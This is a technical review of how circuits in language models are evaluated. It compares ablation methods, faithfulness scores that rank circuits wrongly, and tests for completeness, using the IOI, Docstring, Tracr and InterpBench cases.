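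Li and Janson argue that the manual circuit probably contains the important components, since people selected it by working out what the heads do, and that its poor scores on other tests are partly due to spoofing. This is plausible, but it assumes that the manual circuit is good in order to show that the test is good. Optimal ablation is also a lenient test, because it fits a separate constant for every node with ablated edges. These constants can supply anything that is the same for all prompts in the task, such as a push towards names in general. A high score therefore shows that the circuit can do the task with the best possible constants, and a circuit can get that score even if it leaves out the components that normally supply this fixed information.

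Optimal ablation is also awkward to combine with some search methods, because the best constants depend on which edges the circuit leaves out. ACDC would have to fit them again for every candidate circuit. Methods that learn a mask by gradient descent can learn the constants along with the mask.

### The IOI circuit under other settings

Wang and colleagues describe their circuit as a set of edges, but they tested it by ablating nodes. This leaves every connection among the circuit's 26 heads intact, including some outside the circuit, such as those from the Previous Token Heads to the Name Mover Heads. Miller and colleagues therefore tested the edges as well, and then varied the other settings.

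| Change | Effect on the recovery score |
|---|---|
| Ablating edges instead of nodes | much higher, close to 150% on average |
| Resample instead of mean ablation | lower; statistically significant for nodes but not for edges |
| Ablating at every position instead of only the specified ones | lower |
| More prompts in the reference set for the mean | higher |
| Naming "John" first instead of "Mary" | higher |
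| Averaging the percentages instead of the logit differences | higher |

The edge result is the most worrying because edge ablation at specific token positions most closely matches what Wang and colleagues claim. A few extreme prompts can't explain it, since the median was also well over 100%. Edge ablation removes everything node ablation removes and more, yet the score goes up. The extra connections that node ablation leaves in place must therefore, on balance, reduce the logit difference, so the 87% is partly due to connections outside the circuit.

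The effects of resampling and of the reference set probably have a common cause. A mean over a single prompt is equivalent to resample ablation, and a mean over a few prompts is still skewed towards the names in them. Miller and colleagues suspect that these noisy averages push the model towards particular wrong answers, while an average over many prompts mostly removes information. They reproduced the 87% with only about four reference prompts. An oversight in the code may explain such a small reference set. The public implementation divides the requested number of prompts among all the templates, which leaves only a few for each, and the original code may have done the same. If so, Wang and colleagues would have reported a higher score with a larger reference set.

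The difference in scores between name orders is harder to explain. "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" follows the pattern ABBA, where A is the correct answer, Mary. Swapping the first two names gives BABA. The three-step method of crossing out the repeated name works equally well for both patterns, but the circuit consistently scores higher on BABA. Wang and colleagues combined the two patterns in their average.

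The wide spread over single prompts appears with resample ablation as well as mean ablation. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) used resample ablation to search for the prompts on which a circuit's output diverges most from the full model's. They found that the IOI circuit and the docstring circuit both fail to match the model even on ordinary prompts from their own tasks. The docstring circuit is a set of heads in a small attention-only model that completes the documentation of a Python function with the name of its next argument.

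In the original test of the docstring circuit, which resampled the heads outside it, the circuit was right on 58% of prompts, compared with 56% for the full model. Miller and colleagues also tested this circuit with different settings, and when they ablated edges, mean ablation gave much higher scores than resampling. Restricting the circuit to its specified token positions lowered its scores sharply, which suggests that its heads matter at positions the description leaves out. The same restriction had raised the IOI circuit's score. Readers can't use a fixed correction to convert a score from one method to another.

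### A model with a known circuit

Nobody knows the true circuit in a trained network, so it's hard to tell whether a poor score comes from a flaw in the proposed circuit or in the test. Miller and colleagues therefore used models made with Tracr, a compiler that converts a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. Because people wrote the program, they know exactly what each part of the model does.

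One of these models, X-Proportion, reads a string of letters and outputs, at each position, the proportion of letters so far that are "x". For y, x, z, x, w, it should output 0, 1/2, 1/3, 2/4 and 2/5. The model has two layers with one attention head each, but it doesn't use the first layer's head or the second layer's MLP. That leaves four nodes: the input, the first MLP, the second layer's head and the output.

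The disputed edge runs directly from the input to the head. The head uses this edge only for the position of each token, which is the same for every string. Resample ablation replaces the edge's value with one from another string with the same position information, so the model works as before. By this test the edge isn't part of the circuit. Zero ablation removes the position information and breaks the computation, so by that test the edge is essential.

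Conmy and colleagues had used X-Proportion, along with a second Tracr model that reverses a sequence, to evaluate ACDC and two other search methods. They defined the true circuit by zero ablation, but all three methods searched with resample ablation or an approximation of it, and none fully recovered that circuit. When Miller and colleagues redefined the true circuit by resample ablation and changed the two node-ablating methods to ablate edges, all three recovered it perfectly. The methods had scored lower in the original evaluation because they omitted an edge that made no difference under the ablation they were using.

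Tracr models are much simpler than trained ones, so perfect recovery on them doesn't guarantee success on other models. But if the choice of ablation can change the right answer in a model with four relevant nodes, it can surely do so in GPT-2. This is a problem for studies that rate a search algorithm by how many edges of the manual IOI circuit it finds. Wang and colleagues tested that circuit with node-level mean ablation, so an algorithm that resamples edges may correctly return a different one.

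### A recent circuit and its reference prompts

The same issue came up on a larger scale in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026), which studies how models learn arbitrary labels from examples in the prompt. A prompt might contain a dozen sentences, with "foo" after each pleasant one and "bar" after each unpleasant one, followed by a new sentence for the model to label. The main model is Qwen3-4B, which has 1,152 attention heads. The paper measures success by the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label.

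The test of the circuit kept 67 heads and the late MLPs and replaced the output of every other head at the last position of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. All earlier positions ran normally. The test therefore covers how the model looks up the label, but not how it stored the examples.

Gao and Gao first replaced the heads outside the circuit with their averages over natural text. The circuit then did as badly as a random set of heads or no heads at all. On prompts with rare words as labels, the margin of the right label over the wrong one fell from +1.13 to −0.79. On prompts with symbols such as "foo" and "bar", it fell from +0.55 to −0.88, which makes the wrong label about 2.4 times as probable as the right one. The natural-text averages were 2.5 times as far from the heads' actual outputs as averages over the task's own prompts were. Gao and Gao conclude that replacing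 a thousand heads with natural-text averages puts the residual stream in a state that the late layers have never received as input, so no choice of heads can do well.

They then took the replacement values from prompts of the same kind with the same pair of labels. By then they had checked the remaining heads one by one and added twelve, which brought the circuit to 79 heads. The table compares the two tests. The margins for matched prompts follow from the changes that Gao and Gao report.

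| Replacement | Heads kept | Margin, rare-word labels | Margin, symbol labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | all | +1.14 | +0.55 |
| Averages over natural text | circuit (67) | −0.79 | −0.88 |
| | random set | −0.83 | −0.79 |
| | no heads | −0.82 | −0.81 |
| Resampling from matched prompts | circuit (79) | +0.67 | +0.27 |
| | random set | +0.16 | −0.10 |
| | no heads | +0.19 | −0.14 |

The twelve extra heads could account for part of the circuit's improvement, but the comparison with the random sets is still informative. The circuit does far better than a random set when the test uses matched prompts, but is indistinguishable from one when it uses natural text.

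Gao and Gao say that the circuit keeps about 60% of the margin on both kinds of label. The separate figures are 59% for rare words and 49% for symbols under resampling, and 77% and 60% with matched averages. When they later expanded the circuit to 189 heads, its margin under resampling rose to more than twice the intact model's on both kinds of label. They regard this as evidence that the circuit is complete, at least in the layers where the mechanism operates. It is evidence that the circuit can do the task, but a margin that much larger than the model's means the circuit doesn't closely reproduce the model's behavior.

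The dataset stores each prompt several times in a row with different labels, and the first attempt at a matched reference for the resampling test took replacement values from the next prompt in the file. For a symbol prompt, the next prompt had the same sentences with a different pair of invented labels. The correct grouping of the sentences was unchanged, so the replacement values could help the circuit. The 79-head circuit scored 0.49 above the intact model on symbol labels with this error and 0.28 below it after the correction.

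Another set of prompts used meaningful words such as "animal" and "food" as labels. In this set, the next prompt had the two labels swapped, so the same error supplied evidence for the wrong answer. Gao and Gao found that such mismatches could shift results by up to a nat (the unit of the margin) in either direction, about as much as the entire margin on rare-word labels.

### Choosing a replacement

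Miller and colleagues conclude that researchers should decide exactly which task the circuit should perform before they choose an ablation, because the ablation defines part of the task. On IOI prompts, the model has to predict that a name comes next and then choose the right one. If the circuit should include both steps, researchers need a replacement, such as zeros, that removes the information that a name comes next. They should use averages over similar prompts with random names, which keep that information, if the circuit should include only the choice between names.

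Researchers can choose between averages and resampling in the same way. With averages, the circuit has to supply the answer without other evidence about the names. With resampling, it may also have to overcome evidence for a wrong answer, which is harder. Gao and Gao saw this with meaningful labels, where resampling gave a margin 0.5 to 0.9 nats lower than averages did. They attribute the gap to many weak heads outside the circuit that carry evidence about the answer. Resampling is the better choice for testing whether the circuit outweighs those heads, and averages are better for testing what it can do without them.

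Some of the other choices follow from how the circuit is defined. Miller and colleagues recommend edge ablation for a circuit that consists of edges, and position-specific ablation for a circuit that specifies positions. Otherwise the test includes connections or computations that the researcher never claimed as part of the explanation.

A replacement that seems to suit the task can still disrupt the model too much to be useful. Zero ablation is the obvious risk, but replacing components with their averages over natural text also caused this problem in Qwen3-4B. The best safeguard is to use the same replacement values to test an empty circuit and several random circuits of the same size as the proposed one. If these score as well as the proposed circuit, the researcher needs a different replacement before drawing any conclusion.

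## When the faithfulness score prefers the worse circuit

When a search method returns several candidate circuits for the same task, researchers often choose the one with the highest faithfulness score. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether the higher-scoring of two circuits is the better copy of the model. Often it wasn't, even when both circuits were the same size. But under resample ablation, the higher-scoring circuit was only slightly worse in most of these cases, and the explanation Geng and colleagues propose has less support than they claim.

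### Scoring each circuit twice

The study covers four tasks with published circuits in pretrained language models: IOI, Greater-Than, Docstring (Python documentation) and Acronym, in which GPT-2 small predicts the letters of an acronym. It also covers ten InterpBench models, which are small transformers built to carry out a known computation in known components. The circuits range from 8 heads for Acronym to 963 edges for IOI.

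Geng and colleagues made alternative circuits of equal size by removing some of a circuit's components at random and adding the same number from outside it. They swapped as little as one component and as much as 75% of the circuit, with 30 random versions for each swap size. For most tasks, this gave 180 edited circuits, or 16,110 pairs per task.

Geng and colleagues then gave each circuit two scores. The faithfulness score is the average KL divergence from the full model on 100 validation prompts, with the sign reversed so that higher is better. The other score, Q, is the share of runs on 100 different prompts in which the circuit's top answer matches the full model's, even if the model is wrong. For Greater-Than, Q is instead the share of runs in which the circuit completes the year correctly. They always measured Q under resample ablation, with three replacement prompts for each test prompt,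 but measured faithfulness under resample, mean and zero ablation.

A pair of circuits is misranked if one has the higher Q and the other has the higher faithfulness score. Suppose circuit A matches the model's answer 99% of the time and circuit B 95%, but B has the lower KL divergence and therefore the higher faithfulness score. A researcher who trusts that score will pick B and lose four percentage points of agreement.

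### How often the wrong circuit wins

The table gives the share of misranked pairs among the edited circuits, with the average loss in Q in brackets.

| Task | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% (2.8 points) | 24.7% (6.3) | 19.5% (15.0) |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% (1.2) | 6.2% (1.1) | 53.4% (25.5) |
| Docstring | 5.6% (1.5) | 12.7% (3.6) | 18.6% (5.5) |
| Acronym | 7.8% (4.0) | 20.2% (15.7) | 33.8% (25.5) |
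| InterpBench, range over ten models | 0.7–16.3% | 1.1–21.6% | 8.4–70.2% |

For Greater-Than, choosing circuits by their zero-ablation score is no better than flipping a coin, since it picks the worse circuit about half the time. In two InterpBench models it does much worse. In one of them, the true circuit scored below all 30 rival circuits that were missing three quarters of its edges. Those 30 circuits matched the model's answers 10.8% of the time on average, compared with 99.9% for the true circuit.

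A likely reason is that KL divergence becomes very large when a circuit is confidently wrong. If the model is certain of its answer, a circuit that spreads its probability evenly over ten answers has a KL divergence of 2.3. A circuit that gives the model's answer a one-in-a-million chance has a divergence of 13.8. Inserting zeros might lead the true circuit to make confident mistakes, while a scrambled circuit produces vague output.

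Geng and colleagues then did the same with circuits from search algorithms. They ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP (another method that learns a mask over the edges) 30 times each on every task, took circuits the same size as the published or known one, and compared pairs of different circuits from the same method. On the four language-model tasks under resampling, the score misranked 15.9% of pairs for EAP, 24.4% for EAP-IG, 20.6% for ACDC and 13.2% for Edge-SP. On InterpBench, the rates ranged from 2.5% to 16.2%.

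These rates are mostly higher than for edited circuits, probably because the candidates are closer in quality. EAP-IG's circuits for Greater-Than have an average Q of 99.7%, so they differ little in quality. Many pairs of edited circuits, by contrast, consist of a nearly intact circuit and a badly damaged one, which any reasonable score can distinguish.

A more useful question is therefore how often the score leads to a serious loss. The next table pools the four language-model tasks, and its last column is calculated from the counts that Geng and colleagues report.

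| Circuits | Replacement | Pairs misranked | Median loss in Q | Pairs misranked with a loss of 5 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited | Resample | 5.7% | 1.0 point | 0.7% |
| | Mean | 15.5% | 3.0 | 5.9% |
| | Zero | 32.1% | 14.1 | 21.0% |
| From search | Resample | 18.0% | 0.7 | 0.7% |
| | Mean | 27.6% | 1.0 | 2.6% |
| | Zero | 41.2% | 1.7 | 9.5% |

Under resampling, the faithfulness score ranks a circuit that is worse by five points or more above the better one in fewer than one pair in a hundred. It also never ranked an edited circuit above the original when the edited one was that much worse, in either the language models or InterpBench. Under zero ablation, large mistakes are common.

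The small losses may not be real, because with 100 test prompts and three replacements for each, one percentage point is three answers out of 300. If two circuits would match the model on 97% and 95% of all possible prompts, and fail on unrelated ones, a test on 100 prompts with one replacement each would put them in the wrong order nearly one time in five. Three replacements reduce this error somewhat, but Geng and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the misranking rates. They also don't report how often Q would order two circuits differently on the validation prompts than on the test prompts, which would show how much misranking to expect from small samples alone.

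### Whether Q is the right judge

KL divergence and top answers can also rank two circuits differently without either measure being wrong. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" 51% and "John" 49%. A circuit that gives them 49% and 51% has a KL divergence of less than 0.001, but its top answer differs from the model's. A circuit that gives them 95% and 5% has the same top answer as the model, but a KL divergence of 0.80. Q ranks the second circuit higher, although the first is clearly closer to the model.

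A similar effect may explain the IOI results under mean ablation. When Geng and colleagues swapped 5% of the published circuit's edges, 25 of the 30 comparisons between it and the edited versions were misranked. Miller and colleagues found that the published circuit overshoots the model by about half when edges are mean-ablated. Slight damage could therefore bring the circuit's probabilities closer to the model's while making it get some answers wrong. The plain logit difference, for which higher always counts as better, misranked the published circuit in only 9 of 180 comparisons, compared with 61 for KL divergence.

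Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures need not agree, since a small change can flip a close answer and a large change can leave a clear one unchanged. They reply that they are asking whether this difference leads researchers to choose circuits with worse behaviour in practice, and how much worse. That is a fair question, but in asking it they treat top answers as the behaviour that counts.

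They also repeated the analysis with two other scores. On the search results for the language-model tasks under resampling, the logit difference misranked 16.4% of pairs and the probability difference 17.6%, compared with 18.0% for KL divergence, so the problem isn't specific to KL divergence. However, both alternatives give higher scores to circuits that prefer the correct answer more strongly, so a circuit that overshoots the model's preference can score higher than one that matches the model exactly. Unlike Q, neither measures how close the circuit's answers are to the model's.

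The results for mean and zero ablation are harder to interpret because Q always uses resampling. Someone who considers zero ablation the right test could argue that Q is the score that ranks the circuits wrongly. InterpBench partly answers this objection because its true circuits are known. Their Q is between 97% and 100%, and it generally falls as edits remove more of the true circuit. Q therefore does detect damage to the real mechanism, and a score that ranks the true circuit below a scrambled one is wrong, whichever ablation it uses.

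Q is much less informative about the model's mistakes, which are rare on IOI prompts. The published circuit has a Q of about 99%, but so would a circuit that always gave the correct name.

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026), a related study by the same group, measured agreement separately on prompts that the model gets right and prompts that it gets wrong. Under mean ablation, the published IOI circuit and circuits found by ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning matched the model on 97.3–99.5% of its correct answers but only 11.4–41.7% of its errors. Random guessing between the two names would match half of the errors. The circuits mostly give the correct answer when the model doesn't, even though the three search methods use KL objectives, which reward matching the model rather than the correct answer.

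Small margins don't explain the gap between correct answers and errors on IOI. When Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers that the model had preferred by similarly small margins, the published circuit still matched 94.9% of the correct answers and 14.8% of the errors. Margins explained more of the gap on multiple-choice science questions, where a circuit with 2% of the edges of Llama 3.1 8B matched 80.0% of all correct answers, 54.9% of errors, and 46.7% of the correct answers with margins comparable to those of the errors.

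### Restoring the missing inputs

Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to what they call context distortion. When a researcher replaces everything outside a circuit, the components inside it receive inputs they wouldn't get in the full model, so they compute different outputs. One circuit may depend heavily on a signal from outside, while another happens to work well with the replacement values. The second can then get the higher score even if it is the worse copy of the full model.

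To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs from the search results, with 50 under resampling, 25 under mean ablation and 25 under zero ablation. The two circuits in each pair differed in Q by at least half a point, and the faithfulness score had to favour the wrong one on both the validation and the test prompts. They then restored some of the excluded connections to their full-model values on the same prompt. The circuits stayed the same, and the other excluded connections kept their replacement values.

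They grouped the excluded connections by the node that receives them and restored random selections of these groups, starting with 80% and going down to 5%. They made up to 50 attempts for each pair, ten at each of five levels. An attempt succeeded if the circuit with the higher original Q now had the higher faithfulness score on both sets of prompts. At least one attempt succeeded for 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 under resampling. For 60 pairs, it was enough to restore 5% of the groups, typically the excluded inputs of a single node.

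The experiment shows that the ranking of two circuits can depend on a few signals from outside them. It doesn't show that restoring signals tends to favour the better circuit, because Geng and colleagues never tried it on pairs that the score had ranked correctly, and it might reverse those just as often. With so many attempts, at least one reversal would be likely even if each attempt had only a small chance of causing one. If that chance were 10% and the attempts were independent, 50 attempts would produce at least one reversal 99.5% of the time. Checking the result on new prompts rules out reversals that occur only on the validation prompts, but a restoration can reliably change the order without correcting the cause of the original mistake.

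Geng and colleagues also kept the original Q after restoring signals and recomputed only the faithfulness score. This matters most for resampling, where the original Q and the original score both come from circuits with altered inputs. Altered inputs alone therefore can't explain why Q and the score disagree, and the ranking by Q might also have changed if they had measured it again. They acknowledge that restored signals may supply information that the circuit wouldn't compute by itself. And since they chose the 100 pairs because they were persistently misranked, the 96% isn't an estimate for misranked pairs in general.

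Zhang and colleagues used better controls in a related experiment on the published IOI circuit. They searched for attention heads, each at a particular token position, that would help the circuit reproduce the model's errors. Adding 63 of these raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% on new prompts, while agreement on correct answers fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions with the same structure raised agreement on errors to between 17.3% and 41.3%, with a median of 29.3%. The heads found by the search clearly had a specific effect, but such controls are necessary because the median random addition also doubled agreement on errors.

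They then traced how the added heads changed the answer. In 120 of the 137 newly reproduced errors, feeding the changed signal from the S-Inhibition Heads into the queries of the original circuit's Name Mover Heads was enough to reproduce the error. Part of that signal depends on the object in the sentence. When they replaced what the added heads read from the object with information from the word "snack", the circuit returned to the correct name in 107 of the 137 cases. This is good evidence that heads inside a circuit can give a different answer when they lose inputs from outside, but it doesn't test whether this causes circuits of equal size to be misranked.

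Using values from real prompts doesn't guarantee realistic inputs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which activations lie within a circle of radius r. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the circle even though each coordinate came from a real activation. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it can also activate computations that the model never uses on ordinary prompts.

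The second possibility seems to be rare in some models. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) found that at most 0.8% of successful interventions in GPT-2 and Pythia models relied on neurons outside their normal range. For one type of optimised intervention on a subject–verb agreement task in Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30%. These results transfer only loosely to circuit tests, because Liu and Chen changed the activations at a single layer and token position, while a circuit test replaces most of the network's connections. Their check was also unreliable when individually normal values formed unusual combinations, which resampling can produce.

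## Testing completeness by searching for damaging removals

Wang and colleagues derive their completeness criterion from a toy model M with two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, that share no components. An OR operation combines their results, so the model gets the answer right if either circuit does. If a correct answer scores 1 and a failure 0, then F(C₁) and F(M) are both 1, so C₁ alone is perfectly faithful, as is C₂. But someone who took C₁ for the whole explanation would expect the model to fail without it, when in fact C₂ would still produce the right answer.

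### The incompleteness score

The incompleteness score checks predictions of this kind. A researcher picks a set K of components in the circuit C, removes K from both the circuit and the full model, and compares the results:

incompleteness score = |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

Here C \ K is the circuit without K, with everything else in the model ablated, and M \ K is the full model with only K ablated. A circuit is complete if the score is small for every possible K, though Wang and colleagues don't say how small.

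Removing K = C₁ shows that C₁ is incomplete. The circuit is then empty and scores 0, while the full model still has C₂ and scores 1, which is the largest difference possible in this toy model. The combined circuit C₁ ∪ C₂ passes because it contains everything that affects the answer, so removing any K leaves the same working parts in the circuit as in the model.

On a real circuit, the test goes as follows:

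1. Choose a set K of nodes in the circuit.
2. Ablate K and everything outside the circuit, and average the logit difference over the prompts. This is F(C \ K).
3. Put everything outside the circuit back, keep K ablated, and average again. This is F(M \ K).
4. Record the absolute difference, and repeat with other choices of K.

A single K with a large score shows that the circuit is incomplete, but showing that it is complete would require checking every K.

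### Searching 67 million subsets

The IOI circuit has 26 heads and therefore 2²⁶ subsets, or about 67 million. Wang and colleagues couldn't test them all, so they chose K in three ways. They drew ten subsets at random, removed whole classes of heads such as the Name Mover Heads, and ran a greedy search for the most damaging removals.

The greedy search starts with an empty K. At each step, it draws 10 of the circuit's remaining heads at random, tries adding each to K, and keeps the one with the largest effect. Because the draws are random, each run adds different heads. Wang and colleagues ran the search ten times and saved the five sets with the highest incompleteness scores, including sets from partway through a run.

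There is a discrepancy in how they describe "the largest effect". The main text describes a search that maximises the incompleteness score, but the algorithm in their appendix picks the head v with the largest value of

|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

This formula measures the change in the circuit's own score and doesn't include the full model. It may be a misprint. If it isn't, the search looked for heads that matter to the circuit, and Wang and colleagues used the full model only to decide which sets to save. A search with the intended objective might then have found even worse sets.

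The random subsets and whole classes gave small scores, which suggested that the circuit was complete. The greedy search found scores of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the full model's logit difference. The circuit's faithfulness is also 87%, but this is a coincidence. When the highest-scoring K is removed from both the circuit and the model, their ratios of the correct name's probability to the wrong one's differ by a factor of about 22.

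It isn't surprising that ten random subsets missed this. A random subset contains 13 of the 26 heads on average, and removing half of the circuit may well break the full model too, in which case the two agree because both fail. Wang and colleagues list four of the sets that the greedy search found:

| Heads removed | Classes |
|---|---|
| 9.6, 9.9, 5.5, 5.8, 2.2 | two Name Mover, two Induction, one Previous Token |
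| 9.9, 10.7, 11.10, 8.6, 5.8, 4.11 | one Name Mover, two Negative Name Mover, one S-Inhibition, one Induction, one Previous Token |
| 10.7, 5.5, 2.2, 4.11 | one Negative Name Mover, one Induction, two Previous Token |
| 9.9, 10.7, 11.10, 11.2, 3.0, 5.8, 2.2 | one Name Mover, two Negative Name Mover, one Backup Name Mover, one Duplicate Token, one Induction, one Previous Token |

These sets have four to seven heads, and only 1.4% of all subsets have seven or fewer. Ten randomly drawn subsets would include at least one that small about one time in seven.

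The incompleteness revealed by removing whole classes of heads may also be larger than "small" suggests. Elsewhere in the paper, Wang and colleagues report that removing all three Name Mover Heads lowers the full model's logit difference by only 5%, to about 3.4, but lowers the circuit's to 2.11. If the two figures are comparable, the incompleteness score for that class is about 1.3, more than a third of the model's original logit difference.

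Wang and colleagues found the greedy sets hard to interpret because they mix heads from several classes, and left interpreting them for future work. All four sets include at least one Induction Head and one Previous Token Head, which work together to detect the repeated name. The circuit may leave out another way that the model detects this name. But four sets is a small sample, and if the search used the formula in the appendix, it would have favoured heads that are important to the circuit anyway.

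The true worst case could be higher than 3.09, because a greedy search can miss heads that matter only in combination. Suppose a model has three copies of the same machinery and the circuit includes two of them. Removing any one head breaks at most one copy, so the circuit and the model both still work, and every first step scores 0. The search can detect the problem only after it happens to break one of the circuit's two copies, because breaking the other then makes the circuit fail while the model still works.

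### A simpler circuit that does about as badly

To see how well their tests could tell circuits apart, Wang and colleagues built a naive circuit for comparison. Its 13 heads are the Name Mover, S-Inhibition and Previous Token Heads, two Induction Heads and two Duplicate Token Heads. It has no Backup or Negative Name Mover Heads.

| | Main circuit | Naive circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 26 | 13 |
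| Gap from the full model, \|F(M) − F(C)\| | 0.46 | 0.1 |
| Random subsets and whole classes | small scores | full model does much better than the circuit |
| Greedy search | up to 3.09 | similarly large |

A researcher judging by faithfulness alone would choose the naive circuit, which is half the size and closer to the model. The easier completeness tests favor the larger circuit. For example, when the Name Mover Heads are removed, the naive circuit has no heads left whose function is to copy a name, while the full model's performance barely drops.

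The greedy search is the most demanding of the three tests, but it doesn't separate the two circuits, even though the main circuit clearly better explains what happens when heads fail. The search returns only the worst set it finds, so a circuit that disagrees with the model on a few unusual removals can look as bad as one that disagrees on most removals. Random and class removals are less effective at finding flaws but better at showing how common they are.

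It's also possible that no small circuit could pass. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) restate the requirement as containing every parameter that, when changed, affects the behaviour under at least one ablation of the model. This is strict, because many weak components in a trained network probably make some difference once enough of the strong ones are missing. The full model passes automatically, so a researcher who kept adding components until the worst score was near 0 might end up with most of the network.

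The greedy score would be more useful with something to compare it to. Researchers could run the same search on a circuit known to be correct, such as those in the InterpBench models. A large score there would mean that something other than missing components can raise the score. If the circuit is small enough, they could also test every subset and count how many produce a large gap. The naive circuit has only 2¹³ = 8,192 subsets. Without such a reference, greedy scores from different papers are hard to compare, because searching for longer can raise the score but never lower it.

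### What the test does with a backup

In a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, Niels and Iván examined the definition using toy models small enough to check by hand. One model performs a task with two halves. Node A does the first half, and either B₁ or B₂ can do the second. Normally B₁ suppresses B₂, but B₂ takes over if a researcher ablates B₁. The model scores 1 for doing both halves and 0.5 for doing one.

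The circuit {A, B₁} scores 1, the same as the full model, and contains everything that is active in normal operation. To test it for completeness, take K = {B₁}:

F(C \ K) = F({A}) = 0.5

F(M \ K) = F({A, B₂}) = 1

The incompleteness score is 0.5, so the circuit fails. The circuit {A, B₂} fails in the same way with K = {B₂}. Of the circuits that can do the task, only {A, B₁, B₂} passes.

Niels and Iván think there are arguments for and against requiring a circuit to include its backups. Researchers who want to know how the model gets its answer on ordinary prompts could reasonably leave B₂ out, since it does nothing there. But anyone planning to remove the behaviour from the model needs to know about B₂, because deleting A's partner B₁ would not remove it. The completeness criterion requires the circuit to include B₂.

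One of their objections is that completeness includes faithfulness as a special case. With K = ∅, nothing is removed, and the score is |F(C) − F(M)|. An unfaithful circuit is therefore always incomplete, and a researcher can't tell from a bad score which problem the circuit has. In the backup example, {A}, {B₁}, {B₂} and {B₁, B₂} all fail because they do only half of the task. The test adds new information only for {A, B₁} and {A, B₂}.

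Comparing how much the circuit and the model each lose when K is removed, instead of comparing their remaining scores, would avoid the overlap but let {A} pass. Removing A lowers the circuit's score from 0.5 to 0 and the full model's from 1 to 0.5, so the losses match even though the circuit omits half of the computation. Niels and Iván mention that a relative version of completeness would accept clearly incomplete circuits, which may be why it is better to accept the overlap. Researchers can report the score for K = ∅ separately.

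They also object that the test removes parts of the circuit but never adds any. It shows that {A, B₁} is missing something but doesn't identify B₂ as the missing part. A circuit can also fail the test because it includes too much, since an extra component that hurts performance makes the circuit differ from the model. In another of their examples, two constants cancel, and deleting a node turns an incomplete circuit into a complete one.

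Adding components one at a time wouldn't have found B₂ either, because {A, B₁} scores 1 with or without it. B₂ shows up only if the researcher first removes B₁ and then looks for what restores the score. Wang and colleagues found the Backup Name Mover Heads this way. They knocked out the Name Mover Heads in the full model and traced the output again to see which heads had taken over. So a damaging K gives the researcher a place to look, but identifying the missing parts takes a separate experiment, which Wang and colleagues didn't do for their greedy sets.

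### The removal test

Many papers now use "completeness" for the removal test, which ablates only the circuit and is much cheaper. *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024) adopts it on the grounds that random choices of K give an unreliable approximation. Marks and colleagues put the result on the same scale as their recovery score:

removal score = (F(M \ C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

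F(M \ C) is the full model's score with the circuit ablated, and F(∅) is the score with everything ablated. The ideal value is 0, meaning the model does no better with the circuit ablated than with everything ablated. A value of 1 means that ablating the circuit made no difference.

The removal test is closely related to the original definition of completeness. If K is the entire circuit, then C \ K is empty, and the incompleteness score becomes |F(∅) − F(M \ C)|, the absolute value of the removal score's numerator. If K is empty, the incompleteness score measures faithfulness. Chang and Bergen likewise argue that a complete circuit must be both sufficient for the behaviour and necessary for it. But a circuit can pass both tests and still be incomplete, because it may fail when K contains only part of the circuit.

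For example, suppose each of the OR model's two circuits is a chain of two nodes, a₁ → a₂ and b₁ → b₂, and a chain works only if both of its nodes do. The score is 0 when everything is ablated, so the removal score equals F(M \ C).

| Circuit C | Faithfulness, F(C) | Removal score, F(M \ C) | Highest incompleteness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁, a₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a₁, b₁ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a₁, a₂, b₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
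| a₁, a₂, b₁, b₂ | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The removal test detects the original omission. Without a₁ and a₂, the model still succeeds through the other chain, so the removal score is 1 instead of 0.

But the test also gives a perfect score to {a₁, b₁}, which has only half of each chain. Removing one node is enough to break a chain, so the test can't show whether the circuit contains the rest. That circuit fails the faithfulness test, because neither chain can run. The circuit in the third row is a more serious problem, because it passes both tests but leaves out b₂. The problem shows up only with a choice such as K = {a₁}, where the circuit can no longer do the task but the full model still can, using the second chain.

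Wang and colleagues found that ablating only the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small reverses the sign of the logit difference on the IOI task. That layer would therefore pass the removal test as a one-component circuit, although it can't do the task by itself.

Marks and colleagues saw something similar with circuits of SAE features in Pythia-70M. On subject–verb agreement, ablating only a few features from a circuit eliminated the model's performance. Their circuit for agreement across a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers like") had 86 nodes and recovered just 21% of the behaviour. Destroying a behaviour takes far fewer components than reproducing it, so a good removal score is weak evidence unless the circuit is also faithful. The 200-neuron circuits that Arora and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B have near-perfect scores for both removal and faithfulness. Together, the two scores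 are much stronger evidence than either alone, though a circuit like the one in the third row of the table could get the same scores.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe the two tests in terms of logic gates. A component is an AND gate if it needs all of its inputs, an OR gate if any one input is enough, and an ADDER gate if its inputs add up. The smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness needs every AND input but only one input to each OR gate. The smallest circuit with the best possible removal score needs every OR input but only one input to each AND gate. Both need every ADDER input. The scheme doesn't cover components that lower the score, so it can't describe the whole IOI circuit, but it does explain why the two tests miss different parts of a circuit.

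It also explains why automatic searches tend to return incomplete circuits. Most of them corrupt parts of a clean run and keep the parts whose corruption has an effect. At an OR gate with two working inputs, corrupting the first has no effect because the second still works, so ACDC deletes the first. The second is now essential, so ACDC keeps it. Gradient estimates such as EAP measure each input's effect with the other intact, so they can miss both.

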